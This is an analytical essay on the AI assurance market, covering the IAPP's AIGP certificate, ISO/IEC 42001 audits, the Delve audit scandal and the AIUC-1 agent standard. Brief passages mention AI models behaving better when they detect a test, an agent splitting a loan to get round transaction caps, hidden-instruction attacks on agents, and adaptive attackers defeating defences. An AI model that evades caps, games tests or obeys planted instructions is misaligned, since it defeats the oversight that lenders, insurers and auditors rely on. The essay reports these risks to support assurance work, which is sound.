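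The consortium meant to do this existed by June 2026. techUK, the technology trade association, announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that it would lead the consortium's industry advisory group. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads on professional standards, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute handle measurement. Neither BCS nor the government is neutral. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI. The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out to "drive demand for AI assurance tools and services" in its earlier study of the market.

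One part of the roadmap concerns more dangerous systems. The government expects AI to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks in the near future, and it set up an £11 million fund for new ways to assure highly capable AI. One reason it gave was that "market incentives for investment in this area are currently weak". Dafoe predicted much the same in 2018, and the government agrees even though it is trying hard to expand the market. The fund is small, at about 1 per cent of the industry's value added in one year.

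### The privacy profession moves into AI

Britain is still deciding what an AI assurance professional should know, but the IAPP, a private non-profit association, has been certifying AI governance professionals since 2024. It was founded in 2000 for privacy officers and has more than 90,000 members. Privacy law increased demand for its earlier certificates, and in 2023 it began selling training for a new one, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP).

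In its candidate handbook for the first exams, the IAPP (2024) aims the certificate at staff in compliance, risk management and law, as well as data scientists, project managers and social scientists. Candidates need no particular degree or work experience. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. The exam lasts two and three-quarter hours and has 100 questions, 15 of which are unscored.

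The IAPP doesn't publish the number of people who hold the AIGP. It had more than 4,000 sign-ups for the training when it launched the exam, and *AI governance professionals*, by Casovan, Brown and Ibeji, later noted the sale of the 10,000th course. Course sales differ from the number of holders because some buyers never sit the exam or fail it, and some candidates pass without taking the course. The association's total of 100,000 certifications covers all its certificates, most of which are older and concern privacy.

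The American body ANAB has accredited four of the IAPP's privacy certificates under an international standard for certifying people, but the AIGP is not among them. The British roadmap lists the AIGP among courses that may teach some of an AI auditor's skills, and finds no clear route into the job. Competition is growing. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA, the main association of IT auditors, is adding its own AI governance credential.

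### Backgrounds and pay

Companies have mostly given AI governance to departments they already had. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories and asked which function had primary responsibility:

| Function with primary responsibility | Share |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
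| IT | 17% |
| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

Privacy teams often add questions about AI to the impact assessment they already use for personal data. Only ten of 671 respondents expected to need no additional staff in the following year.

The report emphasizes that where privacy teams were in charge, 67 per cent of respondents were confident they could comply with the EU AI Act. The IAPP ran the survey in spring 2024, before the Act entered into force, so nobody could yet have tested that confidence. The IAPP also represents privacy officers, and it published the report with Credo AI, which sells software to them.

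The IAPP's most recent figures on pay come from a survey of more than 1,600 people in March and April 2025. In *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) found median pay of $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only on AI governance, and $169,700 for those who did both. Some of the $46,700 gap between the first and last groups probably reflects seniority, because companies tend to give a new and visible responsibility to people who are already well paid. The same caution applies to the finding that holders of IAPP certificates earn more. Kanthasamy and Jones acknowledge that this doesn't prove cause and effect, but suggest that employees with extra qualifications tend to be more valuable.

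In the technology sector, median pay was $221,000 for technical AI governance jobs and $205,000 for legal and compliance jobs. Employers there seem willing to pay for technical knowledge, which the certificate covers only at an introductory level.

### What the exam covers

The AIGP syllabus has four parts, which cover the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, how to govern its development, and how to govern its deployment and use. None is about misaligned behaviour, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, the page that advertises the exam, also lists four benefits of the certificate. One concerns AI systems and responsible AI principles, another concerns laws and frameworks, and a third concerns managing risk over a system's life. The fourth, an awareness of debated issues and "unforeseen concerns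 with AI", could cover severe risks but doesn't mention them.

The IAPP revised the exam for February 2026. It expanded a section on the EU AI Act to cover other AI laws, used "system" alongside "model" throughout, and added examples to some items. The changes fit an association whose members have to keep up with legislation.

The public curriculum of ARENA, a London programme that trains engineers for alignment research, has almost nothing in common with what AI governance certificates cover. Its participants write and train neural networks, examine the internals of language models to find out how they produce their answers, train agents by reinforcement learning, and build tests for harmful behaviour. They would not learn from the course whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk under the EU AI Act, or what the lender has to tell a rejected applicant.

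For most people who take the AIGP, the IAPP has chosen the more useful material. techUK points out that most organisations buy AI instead of building it. The lender's compliance manager can't retrain the language model behind the loan agent or examine its internal workings, but can refuse to buy the agent, negotiate its contract, limit its permissions and require a loan officer to review rejections. The IAPP's *AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan) sorts the work in its surveys and in job advertisements from January to July 2026 into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. A compliance manager may be responsible for several of these, but only the technical work, and perhaps some of the assurance, would call for anything like ARENA's training.

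The IAPP's advertising is harder to defend, because the IAPP claims that the AIGP demonstrates that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI. A written exam that many people could pass after 30 hours of study can show that they know the main laws, terms and procedures, but not that they would notice a bad evaluation, let alone make a system safe. An employer who took the claim literally might give a certificate holder a job that needs an engineer.

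One of those 30 hours could also usefully cover an idea from alignment research, that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The lender's manager would not need any mathematics to act on it. The IAPP already brings such subjects to its members. On 4 December 2026 it published an opinion piece by Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, about laws for frontier models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

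The omission matters more if the certificate's holder goes to work for a frontier developer. A governance officer there may have to decide whether tests for dangerous capabilities are good enough to justify releasing a model, or whether to believe a team that reports no sign of deception. Knowing which documents the law requires would help little with either decision.

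## ISO/IEC 42001 and the business of certifying companies

The IAPP certifies individuals, but companies can also be certified, under ISO/IEC 42001. This is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, but they don't issue certificates. A company that wants one hires a certification body to audit it against the standard.

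ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes, not its products, so it sets no maximum error rate and no test that a model must pass. ISO 9001, the much older quality management standard, works the same way. Critics used to joke that a maker of concrete life jackets could be certified under it if every jacket was the same.

### Plan, do, check, act

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow a management cycle known as plan-do-check-act. For the lender with the loan agent, the cycle would look roughly like this:

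| Stage | Clauses | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 to 7: context, leadership, planning, support | Sets the scope, adopts an AI policy, assesses risks, chooses controls, trains staff |
| Do | 8: operation | Runs the controls and repeats the assessments when something changes |
| Check | 9: performance evaluation | Monitors results, audits itself, reports to senior management |
| Act | 10: improvement | Corrects failures and deals with their causes |

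If an internal audit found that loan officers spent an average of eight seconds on each rejection they were meant to review, the standard would require the lender to correct the problem, look for its cause and check later that the remedy had worked. If each officer had 200 files a day, a reminder to read more carefully would not be enough. The best argument for the standard is that organisations should find more of their own mistakes if they look for them regularly.

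According to AI Era's reference page *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard shares its structure with ISO 9001 and with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. A company that already holds one of those certificates can extend its existing audits and management reviews to AI.

Clause 6 requires a risk assessment, in which the organisation identifies what could keep it from meeting its AI objectives, and an impact assessment, in which it considers what a system could do to individuals, groups and society. The standard is therefore broader than the Turku group's definition of AI governance, which includes outsiders' interests only where the law or the organisation's own principles do. A frontier developer could use an impact assessment to examine whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon. It would then have to record the result and consider it in its risk assessment, but the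 standard does not specify which results should stop a release.

### What each organisation decides for itself

The organisation sets the scope of its own management system, so the lender could include the loan agent and leave out its marketing department's chatbots. It also sets its own risk criteria, so it might tolerate wrongful rejections in 5 per cent of cases while a competitor tolerates 1 per cent. Both could get certificates if they followed their own procedures.

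An annex to the standard contains 38 controls, on subjects including internal roles, data, the life cycle of a system, and relations with suppliers and customers. The organisation does not have to adopt them all. It chooses the controls it needs to deal with its risks, checks the annex for anything necessary it has overlooked, and can add controls of its own. It then writes a "statement of applicability", giving a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. The lender did not train its language model, so it might reasonably leave out some controls on training data, but it would find it harder to justify leaving out a control on what to tell the people affected.

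ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so a hospital, a small startup and a cloud provider can all use the same standard. No committee could have set one acceptable error rate for all of them. However, this also means that two certificates may have little in common. An auditor can object that a risk assessment is missing, inconsistent or careless, but has little basis for objecting that the organization has knowingly accepted too much risk.

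### From scoping to certificate

An investor considering buying the lender's loans might ask the lender to get certified first. The lender would agree on the scope with a certification body, which would calculate how many days the audit needs. In the first stage, the auditors mainly review documents, including the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the results of the lender's internal audits. If these are in order, the auditors then interview staff, watch them work and examine records.

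They can check only a sample. If the lender's policy requires a loan officer to review every rejection, the auditors might take 25 of a month's 500 rejections and look for the officer's notes. Their chance of catching a lapse depends on how common lapses are:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of cases without a review)^25

The auditors would have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one unreviewed rejection if 10 per cent of rejections had no review, but only a 40 per cent chance if 2 per cent had none. Auditors of management systems often choose sample sizes by judgement, so a clean result is better evidence against widespread neglect than against occasional failures.

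The auditors then report their findings. A major nonconformity is a failure serious enough to cast doubt on the whole management system, such as having no impact assessment at all. A minor one is an isolated lapse, such as two missing notes. The lender has to fix major nonconformities before it can get a certificate, but for minor ones it needs only an acceptable plan for fixing them. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

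AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024. It covered Q Business, Textract, Transcribe and Bedrock, which lets customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies. AWS completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. This means the auditors saw no departure from the standard in what they examined, but the services themselves could still make many mistakes.

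### ServiceNow's footnote

Scope notes are easy to overlook. ServiceNow, one of Gartner's three Leaders in AI governance platforms, announced that its certificate "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". A footnote limits the scope to the management system that supports ServiceNow's AI, in the company's roles as "AI producer and AI provider". The footnote cites version 1.0 of a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025.

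This scope is wide in one respect, since it includes agents, tools and utilities across ServiceNow's platform, whether they use the company's own models or someone else's, whereas AWS named four services. A new ServiceNow agent would presumably fall under the same management system, though the auditors might not look at it until their next visit, and then only if they sampled it.

The scope is narrower on roles. It describes ServiceNow as a producer, which develops AI, and a provider, which supplies it, but ServiceNow's own staff also use AI. If its recruiters bought another firm's software to screen job applicants, the footnote would not clearly cover that. The announcement also omits the statement of applicability, so readers can't tell which of the 38 controls ServiceNow left out, or why. A customer who relies on the certificate should ask for that statement.

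The announcement also refers to "certified AI services", but ServiceNow's auditors certified a management system. If the lender bought an agent from ServiceNow, it could conclude from the certificate that ServiceNow has procedures for reviewing risk. It would still have to find out for itself how often the agent makes mistakes. The same limit applies to the certificates held by OpenAI and Anthropic.

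### Who checks the certifiers

In most countries anyone may sell ISO certificates. Accreditation is meant to separate serious certifiers from the rest. National or private accreditation bodies check certifiers against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, partly by reading their files and watching their auditors at work. For example, Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, has accredited Bureau Veritas to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (Bureau Veritas, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026).

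Accreditors approve certification firms for particular standards, so buyers need to check which ones. In August 2026 the American accreditor IAS approved Thoropass Certification for ISO/IEC 27001 (IAS, 2026). The approval does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, so it would not cover an AI certificate issued by the same firm.

The rules also forbid certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems. They are stricter than the accountants' code of ethics, which doesn't forbid firms from selling advice. As a result, companies often pay one firm to prepare them for the audit and another to conduct it. Consultancies also have a reason to get certified themselves. KPMG Canada (2026) presents its own certificate as a source of "practical experience and insights we can share with clients". KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), a Swiss sales brochure, says that the standard does not replace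 laws, so the lender would still have to comply with the EU AI Act.

Companies received the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before there was a standard for auditors of AI management systems. AWS announced its accredited certificate eight months before ISO and the IEC published that standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 that adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers. According to *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, auditors needed specific competence criteria because the certification market was new. BSI itself sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and its customers include SASO, the Saudi standards body, which uses AI to help validate laboratory data.

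ISO/IEC 42006 covers conflicts of interest, what auditors must know about AI, how to define the scope, and what a certificate should contain. Judging by ISO's table of contents, nearly half of the standard's 31 pages concern how long an audit should take. Minimum audit times are useful because they make it harder for certifiers to undercut competitors by spending very few days on an audit.

Accreditors can punish bad certifiers, but the public seldom sees them do it. The recent suspensions that ANAB lists are mostly labeled "voluntary" and occasionally "financial", and buyers can't tell from these labels whether the certifiers did poor audits. The American arm of DNV, a large certifier, applied to ANAB for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in February 2024 and voluntarily withdrew in November.

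Two undercover reporters exposed an accredited certifier in Dubai by posing as directors of an electrical company that did not exist and buying it an ISO 9001 certificate. Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance* reports that the accreditor withdrew the certifier's accreditation less than three months after the story appeared. The certifier's other customers, many of them presumably honest, then had to worry about whether their own certificates were still valid.

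### How many companies hold a certificate

There is no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The annual ISO Survey, the obvious source, does not include the standard among the 16 covered in its 2024 results, as reproduced in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The survey counted 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, 676,232 for ISO 14001 (the environmental standard) and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001 was a year old by then and almost certainly had only a tiny fraction as many certificates as ISO/IEC 27001.

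Even these totals are not fully reliable. The reported number of ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76 per cent in one year, from 837,978 in 2023. A mature standard doesn't grow that fast, so most of the increase probably comes from changes in who reported their figures. Estimates for ISO/IEC 42001 based on company announcements would be even less reliable, because companies publicise new certificates but have no reason to publicise lapsed ones.

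### What older standards achieved

Researchers have studied ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 for decades. Much of their work concerns symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the visible forms of compliance without changing the conduct that a rule targets. They have found many cases of it, but also some real benefits from the standards.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. This is good evidence that the certificate is worth having, but weaker evidence that it improves products, because sales also rise when a certificate lets a company sell to customers who require one.

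Pollution is a better test, since regulators keep their own records of it. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates complied better with air pollution law. But *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007), based on interviews at nine certified organisations in Canada, describes much of the adoption as ceremonial, with documents that satisfied auditors and outsiders but had little to do with daily work.

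Both findings can be right, because certified companies differ a great deal. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* that, among plants certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental results than those that did so superficially. Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed 172 certified firms in China to explain such differences, and found that firms took ISO 9000, the family that includes ISO 9001, more seriously when their customers monitored them and seemed likely to punish failures.

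If the same holds for AI, the lender's certificate will be worth more when the investor asks questions about it. But researchers will have trouble finding out, because there is no common measure of harm for a loan agent, a transcription service and a laboratory's data checks. Factories' emissions, by contrast, can be measured with the same instruments everywhere.

### The Delve affair

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that sells software to prepare companies for audits, of helping hundreds of companies get worthless security reports. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, it quickly reached a valuation of $300 million.

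The accusations concern security and privacy, not AI governance. Most involve SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as data security. American companies commonly ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often several months. Others involve ISO/IEC 27001, the GDPR and HIPAA, the American law on health records. Delve also advertised support for ISO/IEC 42001, but the leaked files include no certificates for that standard. The affair still matters for AI certificates, because they depend on the same arrangement of software vendors, auditors and buyers.

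According to Sherry, in *The Delve Scandal*, DeepDelver, who claims to work for a former client of Delve, published the post *Delve* (2026) on 18 March. It relies on a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, with links to clients' draft reports. DeepDelver analysed 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO/IEC 27001 forms, 575 files in total. One stock sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492.

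The test results are harder to explain than the shared wording, which proves little because many companies use the same controls. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor had been unable to test four controls because no client had reported a security incident, changed its key personnel or lost a customer. The conclusion about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

This would be unlikely if the auditors had really checked, as a rough calculation shows. If 99 per cent of companies lose no customer in a three-month period, which is a generous assumption, the chance that none of 259 independent companies loses one is 0.99^259, or about 7 per cent. At 90 per cent, the chance is about one in 700 billion. The calculation is strong evidence that someone wrote the conclusions before looking at the clients, but because the files were drafts, it is much weaker evidence about what the auditors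 did afterwards.

DeepDelver makes further allegations that would fill this gap. Some drafts contained a finished verdict before the client had described its business. Over six months, more than 99 per cent of clients used one of two audit firms, which DeepDelver accuses of signing what Delve gave them. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place and marked employees as trained when they had done no training.

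In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied all the allegations. It said it gives auditors access to the evidence and a draft report, after which licensed auditors "independently test controls" and issue the final version. It also said that customers could choose their own auditors and that the minutes were templates for customers to correct. Delve repeated that it neither faked evidence nor signed reports, and it offered customers free new audits and penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system.

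In a later, more contrite statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve had removed audit firms that did not meet its standards and stopped all automation that touched the audits. He also claimed that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences and stolen the data for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it doesn't help Delve much on the main point, because he confirms that the spreadsheet was real by calling the stolen file "our audit tracking spreadsheet".

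Delve and its accuser agree that the spreadsheet leaked, that Delve supplied draft reports, and that its templates included meeting minutes. They disagree about whether the auditors did their own work, which determines whether the final reports were worth anything. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations "remain unproven". Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, dropped the company. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2, announced in its *System and Organization Controls* that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name.

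The AICPA also told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accountants' work, what to look for. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, audits with identical reports, risk assessments and testing procedures do not meet professional standards. Reviewers often can't detect this from one audit, so where the risk seems high, they may compare about five from different partners. The AICPA planned to start contacting reviewers early in each review of a firm that does SOC 2 work, beginning in June 2026.

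The blog DevelopmentCorporate quotes an alleged internal post from November 2025 in which Kaushik writes that Delve's control system grew out of SOC 2, with changes for HIPAA, ISO/IEC 27001 and the GDPR, and that Delve had added no new frameworks to the platform since 15 January. Nobody has confirmed that the post is genuine, but if it is, it raises doubts about how much the platform supported ISO/IEC 42001.

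### Who pays the auditor, and who reads the report

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. It needs the report for its customers, who rarely see how the auditor worked. The lender, for example, might have a choice between a careful audit for €30,000, which might delay the sale of its loans by months, and a lenient one for €6,000. If the investor accepts either certificate, the lender has little reason to pay for the careful one. This is the "opinion shopping" that BABL AI's auditors warned about.

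DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve fits this pattern. Delve cut the price of a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 once it learned that the client was considering a competitor, and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test. The client adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because correcting them would have taken a week. Many of the client's customers never opened the resulting report. "They just tick some internal box and move on", DeepDelver writes. Others asked for proof, and the client lost several deals because it had none.

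The problem is older than Delve. In February 2026, the month before the scandal, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' concerns that software vendors' promises of speed were pushing audit firms to cut corners. By June, Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, was urging company boards to question "SOC audit mills".

Reading reports more carefully would help buyers only up to a point. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends that buyers interpret the reports instead of collecting them, and warns that companies that relied on flawed ones may be liable. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests checking who designed the auditor's tests and whether the audit firm has business ties to the software vendor. These checks could reveal a lot, but a buyer usually sees only one report, and a report copied from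 a template looks normal until someone compares it with another. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so the comparison became possible only after a leak.

An experiment in India suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories in the state of Gujarat have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, under this system, auditors often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made all the changes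 together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payments alone.

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 works somewhat like the repeated measurements, since accreditors watch some audits. But the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor, and the accreditors charge fees to the certifiers they supervise. Gujarat's regulator could make companies pay into a central fund, but ISO cannot. The investor could instead choose and pay the lender's auditor, although a company with hundreds of customers could hardly accommodate a separate audit for each. An insurer that has to pay when an AI system fails also has a reason to want an accurate audit, which is part of the thinking behind AIUC-1, the newer standard for AI agents.

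## AIUC-1: a standard for AI agents tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The company that wrote it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also arranges insurance for agents that meet it. AIUC launched publicly on 23 July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Two of its three founders came from a frontier developer and a safety organisation, whereas people from compliance, privacy and business software built most of the AI governance market.

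*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the company's founders and investors. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and sales hire. Rajiv Dattani worked with insurers as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, then became chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Brandon Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, led the investment, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. Friedman had seen customers hesitate to adopt GitHub's programming assistant because they worried about intellectual property, and had wanted to back an AI insurer for a couple of years.

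The founders talk openly about severe risks. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist worries about terrorists using AI to create a virus, and about systems clever enough to commit fraud on the scale of Enron's. But he says most of the concerns he hears from companies are more mundane, such as leaked data and brand damage. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC.

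### Fire insurance as a model

AIUC's main argument is historical. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where wooden houses stood close together and often burned. A careless homeowner could set fire to a whole street but did not bear the full cost. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer owned by its policyholders, which spread methods of fire prevention and encouraged people to build in brick. The paper also describes how insurers funded a laboratory that began testing electrical goods, and how they developed crash tests for cars. In each case the insurers paid for accidents, so they had a reason to find out what caused them.

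AIUC wants to repeat this with AI agents. A standard lists the precautions, an audit checks that a company has taken them, and an insurer offers better terms for safer agents. Kvist presents this as an alternative to government rules, which he considers "hard to get right", and to AI companies' voluntary promises, which he says they are already walking back. He predicts a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030. Gartner's largest forecast for AI governance platforms for 2030 is about $1.4 billion.

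Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI agents have almost no loss history, so AIUC uses test data instead. Testers attack an agent and record how often it fails, and the insurer combines that rate with what it already knows about the cost of a data leak or a court case. The first estimates will be rough, because a real fraudster may try something the testers didn't, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. However, an insurer that underestimates the risk will receive more claims than expected and can raise its prices. New York's bias auditors and ISO certifiers get no such correction, though insurers get it only for failures that happen often enough to produce claims.

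### What the standard requires

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In July 2026 it attached that month's release to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 active requirements in six domains. For the lender with the loan agent, they would include the following:

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the loan agent |
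|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent to the data its task needs |
| Security | 10 | Test whether hidden instructions in a document can mislead it |
| Safety | 12 | Stop it from giving medical advice or insulting applicants |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict the payments it can make by itself |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who must approve a change of language model |
| Society | 2 | Guard against its use for cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons |

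An AIUC-1 certificate, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, covers a particular agent that has been tested for failures. The standard calls for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its job, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. The certificate is therefore more informative about the agent's behaviour than anything else the lender could show an investor.

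AIUC-1 recommends transaction caps for agents that act on their own. For example, a lender that capped its total lending to each applicant would stop its agent from splitting one large loan into two. But the standard sets no maximum failure rate. Kvist explains that much of it concerns disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer can read the same kind of report and reach different decisions.

The quarterly revisions let AIUC react quickly. In early 2026 it merged two requirements into others, and the July text includes rules for agents that write software, such as keeping passwords out of the code they produce. In its submission, AIUC also warns banks not to treat an agent's displayed reasoning as a reliable account of how it reached a decision, a concern alignment researchers share. It recommends recording what the agent retrieved, which tools it used and what happened as a result.

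### What it asks about catastrophic misuse

F002, the second of the two Society requirements, is the part of AIUC-1 closest to severe risks. Under it, a company must "implement or document guardrails to prevent AI-enabled catastrophic system misuse", specifically chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. The main evidence is "Results of testing from foundation model developer on CBRN capabilities and mitigations". Monitoring users for signs of weapons development is only a measure that a company "may" take. The other Society requirement, on cyberattacks, follows the same pattern.

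The lender could therefore provide the main evidence for F002 by filing a document from the developer of its language model. This is reasonable, since a lender cannot test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If thousands of business customers asked for such test results, developers would also have a commercial reason to produce them. But F002 does not define which results would be unacceptable, and its main control requires no tests beyond those the developer has already run. Kvist complains elsewhere in the podcast that AI companies are grading their own homework when they publish blog posts about their own security, yet for F002 AIUC accepts the developer's own test results.

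Both Society requirements concern people who misuse AI. If an agent pursued a goal that nobody had given it, the relevant rules would be those on unauthorised actions and tool calls. They could limit the damage whatever the agent's reasons, but they do not require anyone to investigate whether the underlying model has such goals.

Kvist says the societal risks were the most disputed part of the standard, because a company that buys an agent may not care much about them. AIUC included them partly because one disaster could set back the whole industry. The requirements are weak, but AIUC's founders wanted the standard to cover more than their customers were asking for.

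### From first test to certificate

A company that wants a certificate first compares its practices with the standard and adds what is missing. According to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, AIUC then runs the technical tests and an auditor examines the evidence. AIUC reviews the material and issues a one-year certificate. The company that builds the agent pays, and Kvist confirms that prices run from five to six figures.

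Kvist says that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25 per cent of the time in the first round of tests, and that this rate often drops by 90 per cent after the company makes repairs. That would leave a success rate of about 2.5 per cent. Labenz responded by citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper in which human attackers who adapted to the defences got past practically all of them. An agent that has improved against AIUC's attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to new ones. Kvist concedes that AI security is an open research problem, and that how much testing a company does depends partly on what customers will pay for.

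Other vendors have helped spread the standard. Credo AI's customers can collect the evidence for AIUC-1 in software they already have. Drata, a compliance platform, announced similar support on 18 July in *New Framework Support* (2026). Cursor, which makes a programming agent, has a certificate and lets customers request the detailed test results. The lender should ask for detailed test results like these before it buys an agent.

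### ElevenLabs insures its voice agents

ElevenLabs sells software that lets companies build agents to answer telephone calls, make sales and book appointments. On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including invented answers and attempts to plant hidden instructions.

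The policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarises an interview with Kvist. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds that it applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. For example, the policy might pay for the loss if a shop's voice agent promised a caller a refund the shop does not offer. AIUC's insurance can also cover intellectual property claims, defamatory output and faulty use of tools, according to the newsletter Why You Should Join, but ElevenLabs has not announced cover for those.

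In its account, ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness", but does not give the share of tests they passed, the policy's limit, the premium or the insurer's name. Even if an agent passed all 5,835 tests, and the tests were a random sample of difficult calls, one could be 95 per cent confident only that it fails fewer than about one such call in 1,950. ElevenLabs has more than three million agents in use, so if each took one difficult call, about 1,500 of those calls could fail.

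Most of these failures would cause small financial losses, which insurance is well suited to cover. A shop that loses a few thousand dollars to a mistaken refund can file a claim, and the insurer can use that claim to set more accurate prices. The comparison with house fires is fairly good for these risks.

ElevenLabs also uses the certificate for marketing. It tells customers that agents built on its platform are up to 75 per cent of the way to a certificate of their own, and that one customer earned one in four weeks. Customers still have to complete the rest because an agent built on a safe platform can be badly designed. AIUC has similarly warned the Financial Stability Board about relying on evidence that covers only a supplier or its model.

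### One company in several roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes AIUC's conflict of interest as its most consequential problem. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. With ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations publish the standard, accredit the certifiers and issue the certificates. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that AIUC's arrangement creates a conflict at every step.

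The closest precedent is the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also earns money from the companies it certifies, and a company that fails will probably not renew. Schellman says it only assesses and never advises, which removes one conflict of interest. But the client still chooses the auditor, and Schellman does not run the tests or make the final decision.

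AIUC's founders reply that the rating agencies did not pay when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC will. They plan to run it as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for established insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on those policies, so it would earn little or nothing in a year of heavy claims. Kvist adds that if the losses continued, the insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

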